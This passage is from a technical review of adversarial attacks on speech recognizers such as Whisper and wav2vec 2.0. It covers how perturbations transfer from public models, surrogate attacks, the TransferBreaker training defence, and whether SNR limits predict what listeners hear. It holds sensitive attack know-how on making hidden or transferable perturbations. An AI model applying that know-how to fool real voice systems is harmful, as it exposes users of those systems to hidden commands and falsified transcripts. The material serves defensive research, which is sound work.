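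For a recognizer that serves both microphones and uploads, the simplest remedy is to make "no room" one of the transformations in $\mathcal{T}$. With the tailored version of the attack, the training objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S_t} L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where the size limit $S_t$ can be tight for files and looser for rooms. This is an extrapolation from the attack papers, none of which trains a recognizer on its own examples.

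For live speech, the limit should apply to the sound that reaches the microphone, because an SNR computed from the attacker's file does not account for the positions of the loudspeaker and the person speaking. Moving the loudspeaker from 2 metres to 20 centimetres from the microphone makes its direct sound 20 dB louder there without changing the file. An SNR limit measured at the microphone would still not cover Liu and colleagues' attack, which plays while nobody is speaking, so there is no speech to compare it with.

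Liu and colleagues suggest that defenders should process incoming audio in ways that the attacker did not include in $\mathcal{T}$. They found that playing short bursts such as clicks or claps over their adversarial sound noticeably lowered its success, while white noise, which they had included, barely did. This protection lasts only until an attacker adds clicks to $\mathcal{T}$ and reruns the optimization, so a fair test has to let the attacker do that.

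Success rates per play also understate the danger, because an attacker can replay an example. If an example works in 40% of plays and the plays are independent, three attempts succeed at least once 78% of the time. Schönherr and colleagues assume an attacker who makes a batch of examples and uses only the most reliable. Such an attacker needs only one example in 20 to work from outside the office door.

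## Limits on what the attacker knows

PGD follows the gradients of a particular network, so an attacker needs that network's weights to run it directly. Many organizations count on this when they fine-tune a public recognizer such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. An attacker can still download the original public model.

A white-box attack computes δ using the private model's gradients. A transfer attack computes δ on a different, public model, in the hope that it will also fool the private one. In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a model to resemble the private one and computes δ on that. Some attackers can also query the private model and learn from its transcripts, as Biolková and Nguyen did.

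Which perturbations an attacker can find within the size limit depends on the attacker's access to the recognizer. A developer who trains against the worst δ within 27 dB therefore uses part of the network's capacity to resist sounds that nobody outside the organization could compute, which causes extra errors on ordinary speech. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm an attacker can do with the public model alone and how easily the attacker can learn more.

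### Attacks that carry over from public models

Early studies found that targeted attacks did not transfer between DeepSpeech-type recognizers, even when the two networks differed only in their random seed. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, got a different result with wav2vec 2.0. Its encoder first learns from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of the audio (self-supervised pretraining), and developers then fine-tune it on transcripts. When two models came from the same pretrained encoder, untargeted perturbations computed on one at 25 dB gave the other a WER of 80% to 84%.

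Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained encoder, without any transcripts, by searching for a δ that moved its output as far as possible from its output on the clean recording. At 30 dB, this raised the WER of two fine-tuned versions of the encoder from 6.3% to 28.6% and from 3.5% to 48.8%. A larger wav2vec 2.0 model with different pretrained weights stayed at 3.4%. The fine-tuned models had inherited the weakness with the encoder's weights, and Olivier and Raj warned against building private models on public encoders.

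Targeted attacks can also transfer between models. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed perturbations for 85 clips on two public models at once, at 30 dB, and tested them on 12 others. Six of the 12 reproduced between 50% and 81% of the attacker's sentence, measured as one minus the WER against it. The four models without self-supervised pretraining reproduced less than 8%. Olivier and colleagues concluded that this kind of pretraining is necessary for targeted attacks to transfer, probably because predicting hidden audio leads different networks to learn the same features.

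That conclusion does not extend to untargeted attacks on fine-tuned models. Although Whisper was trained on transcribed speech, Nafez and colleagues found that perturbations computed on public Whisper greatly raise the WER of models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned four public recognizers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Across the 12 combinations, WER averaged 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attacks computed on the public model. Fine-tuning two of the recognizers on 1,000 hours of Polish instead of 30 lowered WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

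The paper describes these attacks as nearly as strong as white-box ones, but its white-box tests cover only defended models. The nearest comparison is with the public models, on which the same perturbations gave an average WER of 136%, so fine-tuning removes some of the damage.

The same pattern appears in other fields. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that, in more than 20,000 comparisons on image models, attacks that used only the public weights were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), on classifiers of brain recordings, notes that one public encoder can expose every private system built on it to attack.

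An attacker may also not have the recording in advance. In their study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj also computed a single 30-second perturbation from 70 sentences and added it to other speech. It made Whisper misidentify the language and raised WER by 20 to 40 points, at an SNR of almost 40 dB. They did not test whether it would work on fine-tuned versions of Whisper.

### Training against the public model alone

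In ordinary adversarial training, the attack uses the gradients of the network being trained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that an image classifier can therefore learn to weaken the attack by making its own gradients uninformative. One classifier, trained on attacks that take a single gradient step, misclassified 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradients but about 36% of those perturbed with other networks' gradients. The paper's remedy was to also train on perturbations computed on fixed networks, which the classifier cannot influence.

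Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, propose a threat model for images in which the attacker has every public model for the task but cannot train a new one or query the target repeatedly. They call the white-box assumption unrealistic and train only on perturbations from a few varied public models. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, their classifier had 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack they tried, compared with 36% for the best white-box adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 78%, compared with 63%.

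Nafez and colleagues apply the idea to fine-tuned recognizers. The simplest part of their training method, TransferBreaker, computes each perturbation on the frozen public base model and trains the private target model to transcribe the perturbed audio correctly. Standard adversarial fine-tuning instead recomputes the perturbation on the target model as it trains.

Their justification replaces the loss with a straight line. Let $L_b$ and $L_t$ be the losses of the base and the target. For a small δ,

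$$L_b(x+\delta) \approx L_b(x) + \nabla_x L_b \cdot \delta.$$

Under an L-infinity bound, the δ that makes this largest is $\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_b)$. Putting it into the same approximation for the target gives the quantity that base-only training minimizes:

$$L_t(x) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_b).$$

In standard adversarial training the attacker follows the target's own gradient, and the quantity becomes

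$$L_t(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|_1,$$

where the last term adds up the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. For a ten-second clip, standard training shrinks this penalty by making the network less sensitive to 160,000 samples at once. Base-only training has to reduce its sensitivity along one direction per recording.

A target model can have a low base-only penalty and still be vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights. Suppose a recording has two samples, the target's gradient is (3, −2), and the base's gradient is positive in both samples. The standard penalty is then 5ε, and the base-only penalty is 3ε − 2ε = ε. Fine-tuning can reduce the base-only penalty to zero by changing the target's gradient to (2, −2), but an attacker with the target's weights can still raise the loss by 4ε.

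The argument depends on the loss being close to linear across the whole budget. If it were exactly linear, one gradient step would find the worst δ, but Nafez and colleagues take 10 steps in training and 50 in testing. They cite earlier work in which first-order terms explained much of the observed vulnerability, and they note that a 27 dB limit keeps δ small. The approximation can be poor on image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues found that a one-step attack reached only about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary network, and 7% on an adversarially trained one.

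The argument also assumes that the attacker follows the same gradients as the developer. An attacker who combines several public models, as Olivier and colleagues did, would follow different gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues allow for this by giving their attacker all the public models, whereas Nafez and colleagues consider only the base model. If other people have published Polish versions of Whisper, an attacker could use those as well, and nobody has tested TransferBreaker against such an attacker.

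### Mixed gradients and the latent penalty

Base-only training does poorly against an attacker who copies the training method. Nafez and colleagues used the same recipe to train surrogates on public audiobook speech, then attacked six recognizers, three in Polish and three in Portuguese. The average WER was 23.0% under attacks from the public model and 56.7% under attacks from the surrogates. In response, they added two components to the method.

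The first computes some of the training perturbations from both models. At step j of n, counting from 1, the search direction is

$$\omega_b\,\frac{\nabla L_b}{\|\nabla L_b\|_1} + \omega_t\,\frac{\nabla L_t}{\|\nabla L_t\|_1}, \qquad \omega_t = 0.5\,\frac{j}{n}, \quad \omega_b = 1 - \omega_t.$$

With ten steps, the target's gradient has a weight of 5% at the start and 50% at the end. The mixture is meant to find perturbations that fool both models, because these are the ones an attacker could discover on a third model of the same family. Nafez and colleagues do not claim that it finds all such perturbations, or only those. For each example, training uses either this mixed perturbation or the base-only one, with equal probability.

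The second addition is a penalty on the encoder's output, which they call the latent representation. If $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the outputs of the target's and the base's encoders and d is the number of values in each, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2.$$

The penalty is small when the target represents the altered recording as the public model represents the clean one. Olivier and Raj's attack on the pretrained encoder did nearly the reverse, searching for a δ that made such a distance large. Because the public model is frozen, the penalty has a fixed reference. If both representations came from the target and could change during training, the target could make the penalty zero by giving every recording the same output.

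The full loss is the sum of the loss on the clean recording, four times the loss on the altered one and 2.5 times the penalty. On the same six recognizers, the mixed gradients lowered average WER under attacks from surrogates from 56.7% to 44.5%, but raised WER under attacks from the public model from 23.0% to 26.6%. Adding the latent penalty lowered WER to 43.1% against surrogates and 24.0% against the public model.

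### Results against attackers with only the public model

The WERs below are averages of Nafez and colleagues' figures over the three languages. The first number in each cell is for clean speech, and the second is for speech with 27 dB perturbations computed on the public model.

| Recognizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper Medium | 15.6 / 93.4 | 19.0 / 48.4 | 17.8 / 27.5 |
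| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 18.3 / 100.4 | 24.0 / 41.4 | 22.4 / 31.4 |
| MMS | 15.9 / 93.1 | 20.5 / 38.0 | 18.5 / 26.4 |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 15.7 / 83.4 | 17.5 / 43.4 | 16.9 / 26.0 |
| Average | 16.4 / 92.6 | 20.3 / 42.8 | 18.9 / 27.8 |

TransferBreaker's WER under attack was 9 to 26 points lower than that of standard adversarial fine-tuning in all 12 combinations of recognizer and language, which is too consistent to be chance. It also made fewer errors on clean speech on average, as expected from the argument about wasted capacity. Longer standard training did not close the gap. When Nafez and colleagues doubled it from four epochs to eight, WER under attack on Polish Whisper Medium fell from 44.0% to 41.5%, while four epochs of base-only training gave 22.4%.

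The method also worked with only about two and a half hours of speech per language, expanded by augmentation. It lowered Whisper Medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese.

The two additions are not needed against this attacker. On the nine combinations where Nafez and colleagues report results for both methods, the average word error rate under attack was 27.3% with base-only training and 28.4% with the full method.

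Such a large gain could come from training and testing with nearly the same attack. Nafez and colleagues tested for this by using seven other search methods, which had made little difference on Polish Whisper. These included plain PGD with 1,000 steps, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a method that concentrates the perturbation on speech rather than pauses. Averaged over all six Polish and Portuguese recognizers, WER ranged from 22.4% to 26.0% with these methods, compared with 24.0% with the team's own attack.

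The strongest method added random shifts, stretches and filters to the attack at each step, so the headline figure of 27.8% may be about two points too low. The weakest was an adaptation of AutoAttack, a standard test suite for image classifiers. Two of its four parts need a classifier's scores or decision boundaries and have no equivalent for transcripts, so its weak result means little.

### Attackers who know more

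Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0, each in Polish and Portuguese, are the four cases for which Nafez and colleagues tested the widest range of attackers. The average WERs are:

| What the attacker has | Base-only training | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 16.1 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| The public model | 24.7 | 40.6 | 25.9 |
| The training recipe and other speech | 57.8 | not reported for these four | 44.6 |
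| The recipe and the private training data | not tested | not tested | 49.1 |
| The private weights | 65.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

TransferBreaker greatly outperforms standard adversarial fine-tuning only when the attacker is limited to the public model. When the attacker has white-box access, both methods give WERs between 54% and 62% and never differ by more than 0.6 points. Base-only training does worse than both, by about eight points on average, which fits the two-sample example. Ignoring perturbations that only a white-box attacker could find leaves the recognizer more exposed to that attacker. TransferBreaker avoids this by putting some of the target's gradient back into training.

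Nafez and colleagues report an average WER under surrogate attack of 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning and 43.1% for TransferBreaker, over six recognizers. The 1.9-point difference comes from single training runs, and some of their other results vary erratically by more than that. For example, giving the two gradients equal weight at every step raised WER by 4.9 points, but reversing the order in which the weights change raised it by only 0.7. They also do not say whether the surrogates used against the standard models had gone through standard training themselves, which would be the fair test. TransferBreaker did beat a simpler combination of base-only and standard perturbations on all six recognizers, by 0.8 to 4 points, so it probably has a small real advantage over that combination.

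An attacker who uses more computation can raise WER slightly further. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on six checkpoints from the surrogate's training at once, which took about 12 times as much gradient computation and raised WER by another two to three points.

None of these tests covers targeted attacks or playback in a room.

### How secret the weights are

The surrogate that had the recipe, the private training data and the same starting weights as the target differed from it only in its random seed. Keeping the final weights from that attacker lowered WER under attack by about nine points. The defender loses most of the protection earlier, when the attacker learns the recipe and trains on other speech, which raises WER by about 19 points. A published defence cannot rely on attackers not knowing how it works.

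Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot train a surrogate network, either for lack of data or because the expense outweighs the gain. This assumption was debatable for images in 2023 and is hard to defend for fine-tuned speech recognizers, because public collections of transcribed speech cover many languages and a TransferBreaker training run takes less than a day on one consumer graphics card.

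An attacker can also learn about a private recognizer from each transcript it returns. The attacker could send it ordinary speech and train the surrogate on the transcripts, including their characteristic mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier researchers had already built surrogates of black-box models from their predictions. Nafez and colleagues' attacker never queries the target, so their surrogate results may understate what a customer of the service could do. Limiting the number of queries would help, though queries made to train a surrogate look much like normal use.

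Weights can also become public later. The best model of Tramèr and colleagues won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other teams attacked it without seeing its weights. After Tramèr and colleagues published the model, anyone could compute gradients on it. It remained useful, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it, but its first-round score no longer measured its robustness to the attackers it faced. A recognizer that runs on customers' phones is exposed to such attackers from the start, because a skilled attacker can extract the weights from the device.

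The best reply to these objections is that white-box training gives speech recognizers little protection. Even after standard adversarial fine-tuning, which assumes the strongest attacker, WER under white-box attack is about 58%, too high for dictation or captions. Training against the weaker attacker instead sacrifices very little measured protection and gains about 15 points against the attack that takes the least effort. This supports using TransferBreaker for training, though developers who publish the weights or ship them in an app should report the white-box figure.

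## Does a decibel figure say what a listener hears?

Nafez and colleagues set their limit at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 27 dB to keep perturbations "nearly imperceptible". *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of music classifiers, repeats a looser rule that people do not notice noise at an SNR of 20 dB or above. Researchers who work with masking thresholds distrust such rules. Schönherr and colleagues write that SNR does not measure perceptible noise, and Eisenhofer and colleagues call even segmental SNR only a rough approximation of perceived quality.

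Turning up a given noise makes it easier to hear. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) confirmed this in a user study, where people noticed the attacks more easily at lower SNRs. Researchers disagree about whether a single SNR can guarantee inaudibility for every recording and every kind of perturbation.

The ten-second example clip gives some reason to doubt that a decibel figure is enough to predict what a listener hears. Hiss at 27 dB raises the energy in the clip's pauses by 13 dB, while hiss at 40 dB is only as strong as the background noise already there and raises it by 3 dB. If the speaker had been somewhere noisier, with a background RMS of 0.005 instead of 0.0005, the 27 dB hiss would raise the energy in the pauses by less than 1 dB, and most listeners would probably miss it.

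### Eighty listeners and three questions

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. Each person took one of three 20-question tests and could replay the clips. The researchers removed three people who wrongly answered questions with obvious answers.

In the first test, people heard one clip and said whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoing or people talking. In the second, they heard two versions of a clip and picked the more natural one, knowing that one had been made by modifying the other. In the third, they said whether two clips were identical. The altered clips came from either Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits amplitude, or the masking attack, and both attacks used the same target sentences. Qin and colleagues later repeated the tests with examples optimized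 to still work in simulated rooms.

| Answer | Original | Amplitude-limited | Masked | Amplitude-limited, for rooms | Masked, for rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This clip has noise" | 19% (6% in the room tests) | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Picked the original from a pair | – | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| "These two clips differ" | 15% | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |

When listeners heard clips alone, masked examples did not differ significantly from clean ones. With the original to compare, listeners picked out the masked version 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reporting only one of these results can make the same attack sound either inaudible or detectable.

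How often people hear noise in clean clips also depends on the other clips in the test. They heard it in 19% of the originals in the file tests and 6% in the room tests. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to contrast, since a clean clip is easier to recognize next to obviously noisy ones. The 23% for files should therefore be compared with 19%, and the 83% for rooms with 6%.

Signal detection theory offers a way to compare the first two tests. It computes a sensitivity d′, which is 0 when listeners cannot tell two kinds of clip apart and which does not depend on how readily they answer "noisy":

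$$d'_{\text{one clip}} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad d'_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{2}\,z(p).$$

H is the share of altered clips that people called noisy, F is the share of originals they called noisy, p is the share of pairs they got right, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the amplitude-limited examples, d′ is 1.29 with either one clip or a pair. For the masked examples, it is 0.14 with one clip and 0.58 with a pair. People apparently notice the amplitude-limited noise without a reference, but notice the masked noise mainly when they can compare it with the original. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the pattern does not hold for the masked room examples, where d′ is 2.5 with one clip and 1.7 with a pair, and because it pools people who may have answered by different standards.

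The first test is the most realistic for a smart speaker in someone's kitchen, because the owner never hears the original. The other two are more realistic when an author checks a published recording against the master copy.

Online testing probably made the attacks seem harder to hear than they are. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) says that researchers cannot easily control hearing ability or equipment on Mechanical Turk, and argues that claims of imperceptibility need tests in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. Replays and practice had the opposite effect. Qin and colleagues' listeners became about 3% better at spotting altered clips in the second half of the test.

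Qin and colleagues do not report the SNR of the clips, so these percentages cannot be matched to a decibel level. The study shows that masking makes an attack on files much harder to hear than an amplitude limit does, but not whether people can hear a perturbation at 27 dB.

### Tests in a chamber and at home

Schönherr and colleagues tested listeners in a soundproof chamber with headphones. In the transcription test, 22 non-native English speakers each typed out 21 clips: nine originals, nine adversarial clips (three for each of three tolerances above the hearing threshold), and three containing only the difference between an adversarial clip and its original. Word error rates were nearly identical for original and adversarial clips, and nobody recognized any speech in the difference signals. This shows that the attack leaves the sentence intelligible and the hidden command unintelligible,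 but a clip with a loud hiss could pass the same test.

In their second test, Schönherr and colleagues asked thirty people to rate the quality of versions of nine recordings (three each of speech, music and birdsong) from 0 to 100, with the original hidden among them. Listeners often scored the masked versions close to the original for only one recording, which was of birdsong. This format, known as MUSHRA, is a weak choice here because engineers mainly use it for audio of intermediate quality and have other tests for small impairments (Vadillo and Santana, 2020, *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*). Schönherr and colleagues also used the unmasked attack as the deliberately bad version and discarded listeners who repeatedly rated it above 90, which excluded anyone who could not hear the attack.

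The chamber study includes one direct comparison of SNR with listener ratings. The successful examples had an average SNR of 21.8 dB when the attack could exceed the hearing threshold by 20 dB and 19.4 dB when it could not exceed it at all, so the stricter setting was noisier by SNR. It was less noisy by Schönherr and colleagues' own measure of perceptible noise, which was 3.1 dB for the strict setting and 5.5 dB for the loose one on speech after 500 steps. Listeners rated the strict setting slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

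Ettenhofer et al. surveyed 25 colleagues and friends, who used their own phones or computers. About two-thirds wore headphones, and 88% said their surroundings were mostly or completely silent. The questions most likely to teach people what an attack sounds like came late in the survey. Each person judged two clips of each kind, so each percentage in the table is based on only about 50 answers.

| Kind of clip | Mean SNR | "Clean" | "Identical to the original" | Average quality rank (1 is best) |
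| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 82% | 90% | – |
| Energy-limited | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Masked | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Energy-limited, for rooms | 15.6 dB | 2% | not asked | 3.68 |
| Masked, for rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

Listeners ranked the energy-limited attack and the masked attack for rooms almost equally on "quality and clarity", although their SNRs differed by 19 dB. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that SNR cannot rank perturbations of different kinds. The similar ranks do not show that the two attacks were equally audible, because listeners were not ranking audibility, and they called the energy-limited clips clean slightly more often.

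Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners picked the original from a pair 80% of the time, whether the other clip came from the energy-limited attack or the masked one. Masking therefore gave no advantage, whereas Qin and colleagues' listeners found the masked version much harder to pick out. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners also called 64% of masked clips unclean, while Qin and colleagues' listeners called 23% noisy. Ettenhofer and colleagues mentioned manipulation in their question, but the wording cannot explain much of this gap because the two groups doubted the original clips about equally often (18% and 19%). Ettenhofer and colleagues' perturbations were probably louder relative to the masking threshold, or their listeners heard better.

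### Hearing noise and hearing words

Some studies call an attack stealthy because people still hear the original words. *SirenAttack* (2019) played short spoken commands to people on Mechanical Turk, who recognized 93.5% of the legitimate clips and 92.0% of the adversarial ones. But 38.5% of participants found the adversarial clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. The paper concludes that its attack is stealthy, which is fair if the attacker only needs people to hear the original command.

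Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, played each example to 25 people and gave them more help with each playback. They first asked whether the listeners had heard anything abnormal, then told them that the clip contained a voice and asked for the words, and finally offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six examples, only one or two people picked the right phrase. Guessing would have produced about three, so the listeners could not identify the command. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the examples "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable to humans". The phrase test supports the claim that they sound like noise, but not that they are almost unnoticeable, since people can notice a noise without understanding it.

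*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* tested how much the content of the perturbation matters by playing 37 volunteers two kinds of attack that had fooled voice assistants. One mixed a spoken command into another recording at 7 dB, and every listener heard talking. The other used optimized audio at 9 to 10 dB, and between 26% and 32% of answers, depending on the assistant, reported talking. After one playback, listeners could repeat more than half of the command in 84% to 88% of cases for the plain mixture and in 4% to 12% for the optimized audio. The difference of two or three decibels is too small to explain these results. People are very good at following a second voice, and SNR does not distinguish a voice from a hiss of the same energy.

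*Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021) proposes another masking-based attack, and its user study asked participants whether that attack or Carlini and Wagner's was noisier. This comparison also leaves open whether listeners can hear the perturbations, since both could be plainly audible.

### The common limits put to the test

Papers on speech attacks often accept perturbations below −32 dB peak-relative. Vadillo and Santana tested this convention on a network that recognizes one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". They used universal perturbations, each of which has to work on any recording of a given command, because perturbations made for single clips were too quiet to hear. Eighteen people judged the results, and 36 did so in the journal version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022). Both versions conclude that the usual metrics do not reliably measure how similar two clips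 sound.

Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, scores clips with the conventional measure and with one of their own. One clip scores −35 dB on the conventional measure and −8 dB on theirs, while another scores −30 dB and −13 dB, so the two measures rank the clips in opposite order. According to the University of the Basque Country's *how to fool audio models for ai*, the researchers' method takes account of the parts of a clip where people detect a perturbation most easily. Vadillo says there that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different metrics. His results come from a small command classifier and from perturbations made to work on any recording, which are louder than those made for a single clip, so they are weak evidence of how audible an ordinary attack on Whisper would be. They do show that passing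 the −32 dB test does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible.

*WaveGuard* (2021), which presents a method for detecting adversarial audio, calls an L-infinity bound of 500 on the 16-bit scale "fairly perceptible". On the example clip, which peaks at half of full scale, that bound is −30 dB relative to the peak, only 2 dB above the level that other papers accept. *WaveGuard* also lists bounds of 400 and 100 from earlier attacks, which correspond to −32 and −44 dB. Flat perturbations at those two bounds have SNRs of 12 and 24 dB on this clip.

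Listeners could also hear perturbations that met the 20 dB rule. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, they compared original and adversarial versions of songs and on average heard a difference in every pair. Most described it as a small background noise that did not affect the genre. Some of the noise may have come from the method, which attacks a spectrogram and then rebuilds the audio from it.

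### STOI and PESQ at 27 dB

Nafez and colleagues used two automatic scores and no listening test. About four hours of Polish adversarial audio at 27 dB scored 0.97 on STOI and 3.0 on PESQ. The perturbation's energy varied by only about 5% from frame to frame, so it would sound like a steady hiss. They write that it "may be faintly audible during pauses", which is a weaker claim than near-imperceptibility.

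STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how well people can understand the words. It splits the clean and altered recordings into 15 frequency bands and follows the loudness in each band over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. The score is the average correlation between the two recordings:

$$\mathrm{STOI} = \frac{1}{JM}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{corr}\big(X_{j,m},\,\tilde Y_{j,m}\big),$$

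where X is the clean loudness pattern in band j and stretch m, and $\tilde Y$ is the altered one after rescaling and a limit on extreme values. A steady hiss hardly changes the pattern of loud and quiet moments under speech, so STOI stays near 1. The standard procedure also discards frames in which the clean recording is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame. The pauses in the example clip are that quiet, so STOI would ignore them, and the pauses are exactly where a listener would hear the hiss.

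PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) is a telephone-industry standard from 2001. It aligns the original and altered recordings, brings both to a standard listening level, converts them into loudness over time and frequency, and turns the differences into a score of at most about 4.5. Added sounds lower the score more than missing ones. Its designers fitted the score to people's ratings of telephone speech with distortions such as coding errors and lost packets.

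PESQ does count the hiss in the pauses, and Nafez and colleagues attribute most of the lost quality to that hiss. They describe a score of 3.0 as fair to good, but an unaltered recording scores well above that, which counts against the claim that the perturbations are nearly imperceptible. However, PESQ estimates average quality, not the chance that somebody notices a difference. It was not fitted to adversarial perturbations, and it assumes a fixed listening level, so the score doesn't reflect the effect of changing the volume.

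Other results also show that PESQ follows SNR only loosely. In the student poster *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Parveez measured three attacks on 113 clips of read English, including AdvReverb, which disguises the perturbation as echoes.

| Perturbation | Mean SNR | Mean PESQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nafez and colleagues, PGD | 27 dB (limit) | 3.0 |
| Parveez, PGD on Whisper | 24.7 dB | 2.1 |
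| Szurley and Kolter, weighted by masking | 24.1 dB | 4.0 |
| Parveez, Carlini and Wagner's attack on wav2vec 2.0 | 18.9 dB | 1.6 |
| Parveez, AdvReverb on Whisper | 18.7 dB | 2.1 |

At an SNR of about 24 dB, PESQ scores range from 2.1 to 4.0. Part of that spread may come from the recordings or the software, since PESQ has a telephone-band and a wideband version whose scores are not interchangeable. It is safer to compare scores within Parveez's poster, where echoes score half a point higher than additive noise at the same SNR.

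### Attackers who can afford noise

Inaudibility matters only if someone hears the altered audio and would act on it. When a program transcribes uploaded files in bulk, the attacker can add noise as long as people could still follow the words. That limit is far looser than 27 dB. Ettenhofer and colleagues asked people to transcribe each kind of clip, and everyone got the sentence right, even for masked room examples with an average SNR of 3.6 dB. Each person transcribed only one version, so only about five people heard each kind.

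An attacker who posts a video to get past automatic moderation has human listeners, but they already expect poor sound. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, has a separate category, "noisy audio", for audio that people hear as noise but the system accepts as legitimate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* argues that some noise is acceptable because surroundings are noisy and equipment sometimes malfunctions. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* tests only whether listeners find the audio plausible, which it calls a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. Liu and colleagues' attack sounds like a phone notification or a car horn, so it meets that requirement without being quiet.

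An attacker has much less freedom when the victim can hear the audio, as when playing a hidden command to a smart speaker with its owner in the room or tampering with a recording that the victim will listen to again. In both cases, a masking limit with a margin describes the constraint better than an SNR. A developer who does not know which attacker to expect cannot use audibility to rule out loud perturbations and has to rely on intelligibility instead.

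### An experiment that could settle it

The listening tests compare attacks that differ in both SNR and masking, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require varying each while holding the other fixed. The masking margin here is how far the most exposed part of a perturbation lies above or below the masking threshold. Researchers can change the margin at a fixed SNR by moving the same energy from under a strong vowel into a pause. They can change the SNR at a fixed margin by filling more or fewer frequency bins to the same level relative to the threshold.

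Testing three SNRs (20, 27 and 34 dB) at three margins (12 dB below the masking threshold, at it and 12 dB above it) would give nine conditions on the same set of clips. On some clips, it may be impossible to keep a perturbation at 20 dB SNR 12 dB below the threshold, because the speech does not mask that much energy. The set should include both clean studio recordings and noisy phone recordings. Each condition also needs a control using ordinary noise with the same spectrum and timing as the perturbation, to check whether listeners notice adversarial sounds more easily than other sounds.

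Listeners would take an ABX test, in which they hear clips A and B and then say which one matches a third clip, X. Neither they nor the person running the session should know the condition. If the perturbation is inaudible, listeners will be right about half the time. Detecting a true rate of 55% with 80% power takes about 615 answers per condition, or about 15 from each of 40 people. With 50 answers, the number Ettenhofer and colleagues used for each percentage, a test would reliably detect only rates above about 67%. Some pairs would be identical to measure false alarms, as in *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), where 9 of the 30 pairs were identical. A separate group should hear single clips and answer an open question about noise, because people who have taken an ABX test know what to listen for.

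The listening sessions need calibrated headphones and at least two playback levels, such as 60 and 80 dB SPL. When speech plays at 60 dB, a hiss 27 dB below it plays at 33 dB, which people can hear in a soundproof chamber but might miss over the ventilation in an office. Running part of the test with recorded office noise would show how much the listener's surroundings hide.

If SNR determines what people hear, they will detect perturbations equally often at every masking margin when the SNR is the same. If the margin determines it, a perturbation at 20 dB will be no easier to hear than one at 34 dB with the same margin. Ettenhofer and colleagues' results make the second outcome more likely, at least at a single volume. The two playback levels would then test the weakest part of the masking model, which is that its thresholds hold only for the volume it assumes.

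## Does robustness under one limit carry over to another?

Developers train a recognizer against one or a few perturbation budgets, but attackers don't have to stay within them. A budget is a set of allowed perturbations, so if budget B contains every perturbation in budget A, the worst loss over A cannot exceed the worst loss over B. A recognizer that withstands every perturbation allowed at 27 dB therefore also withstands every one allowed at 32 dB, because the 32 dB budget contains only the quieter ones. This does not guarantee robustness at 22 dB, which also allows louder perturbations.

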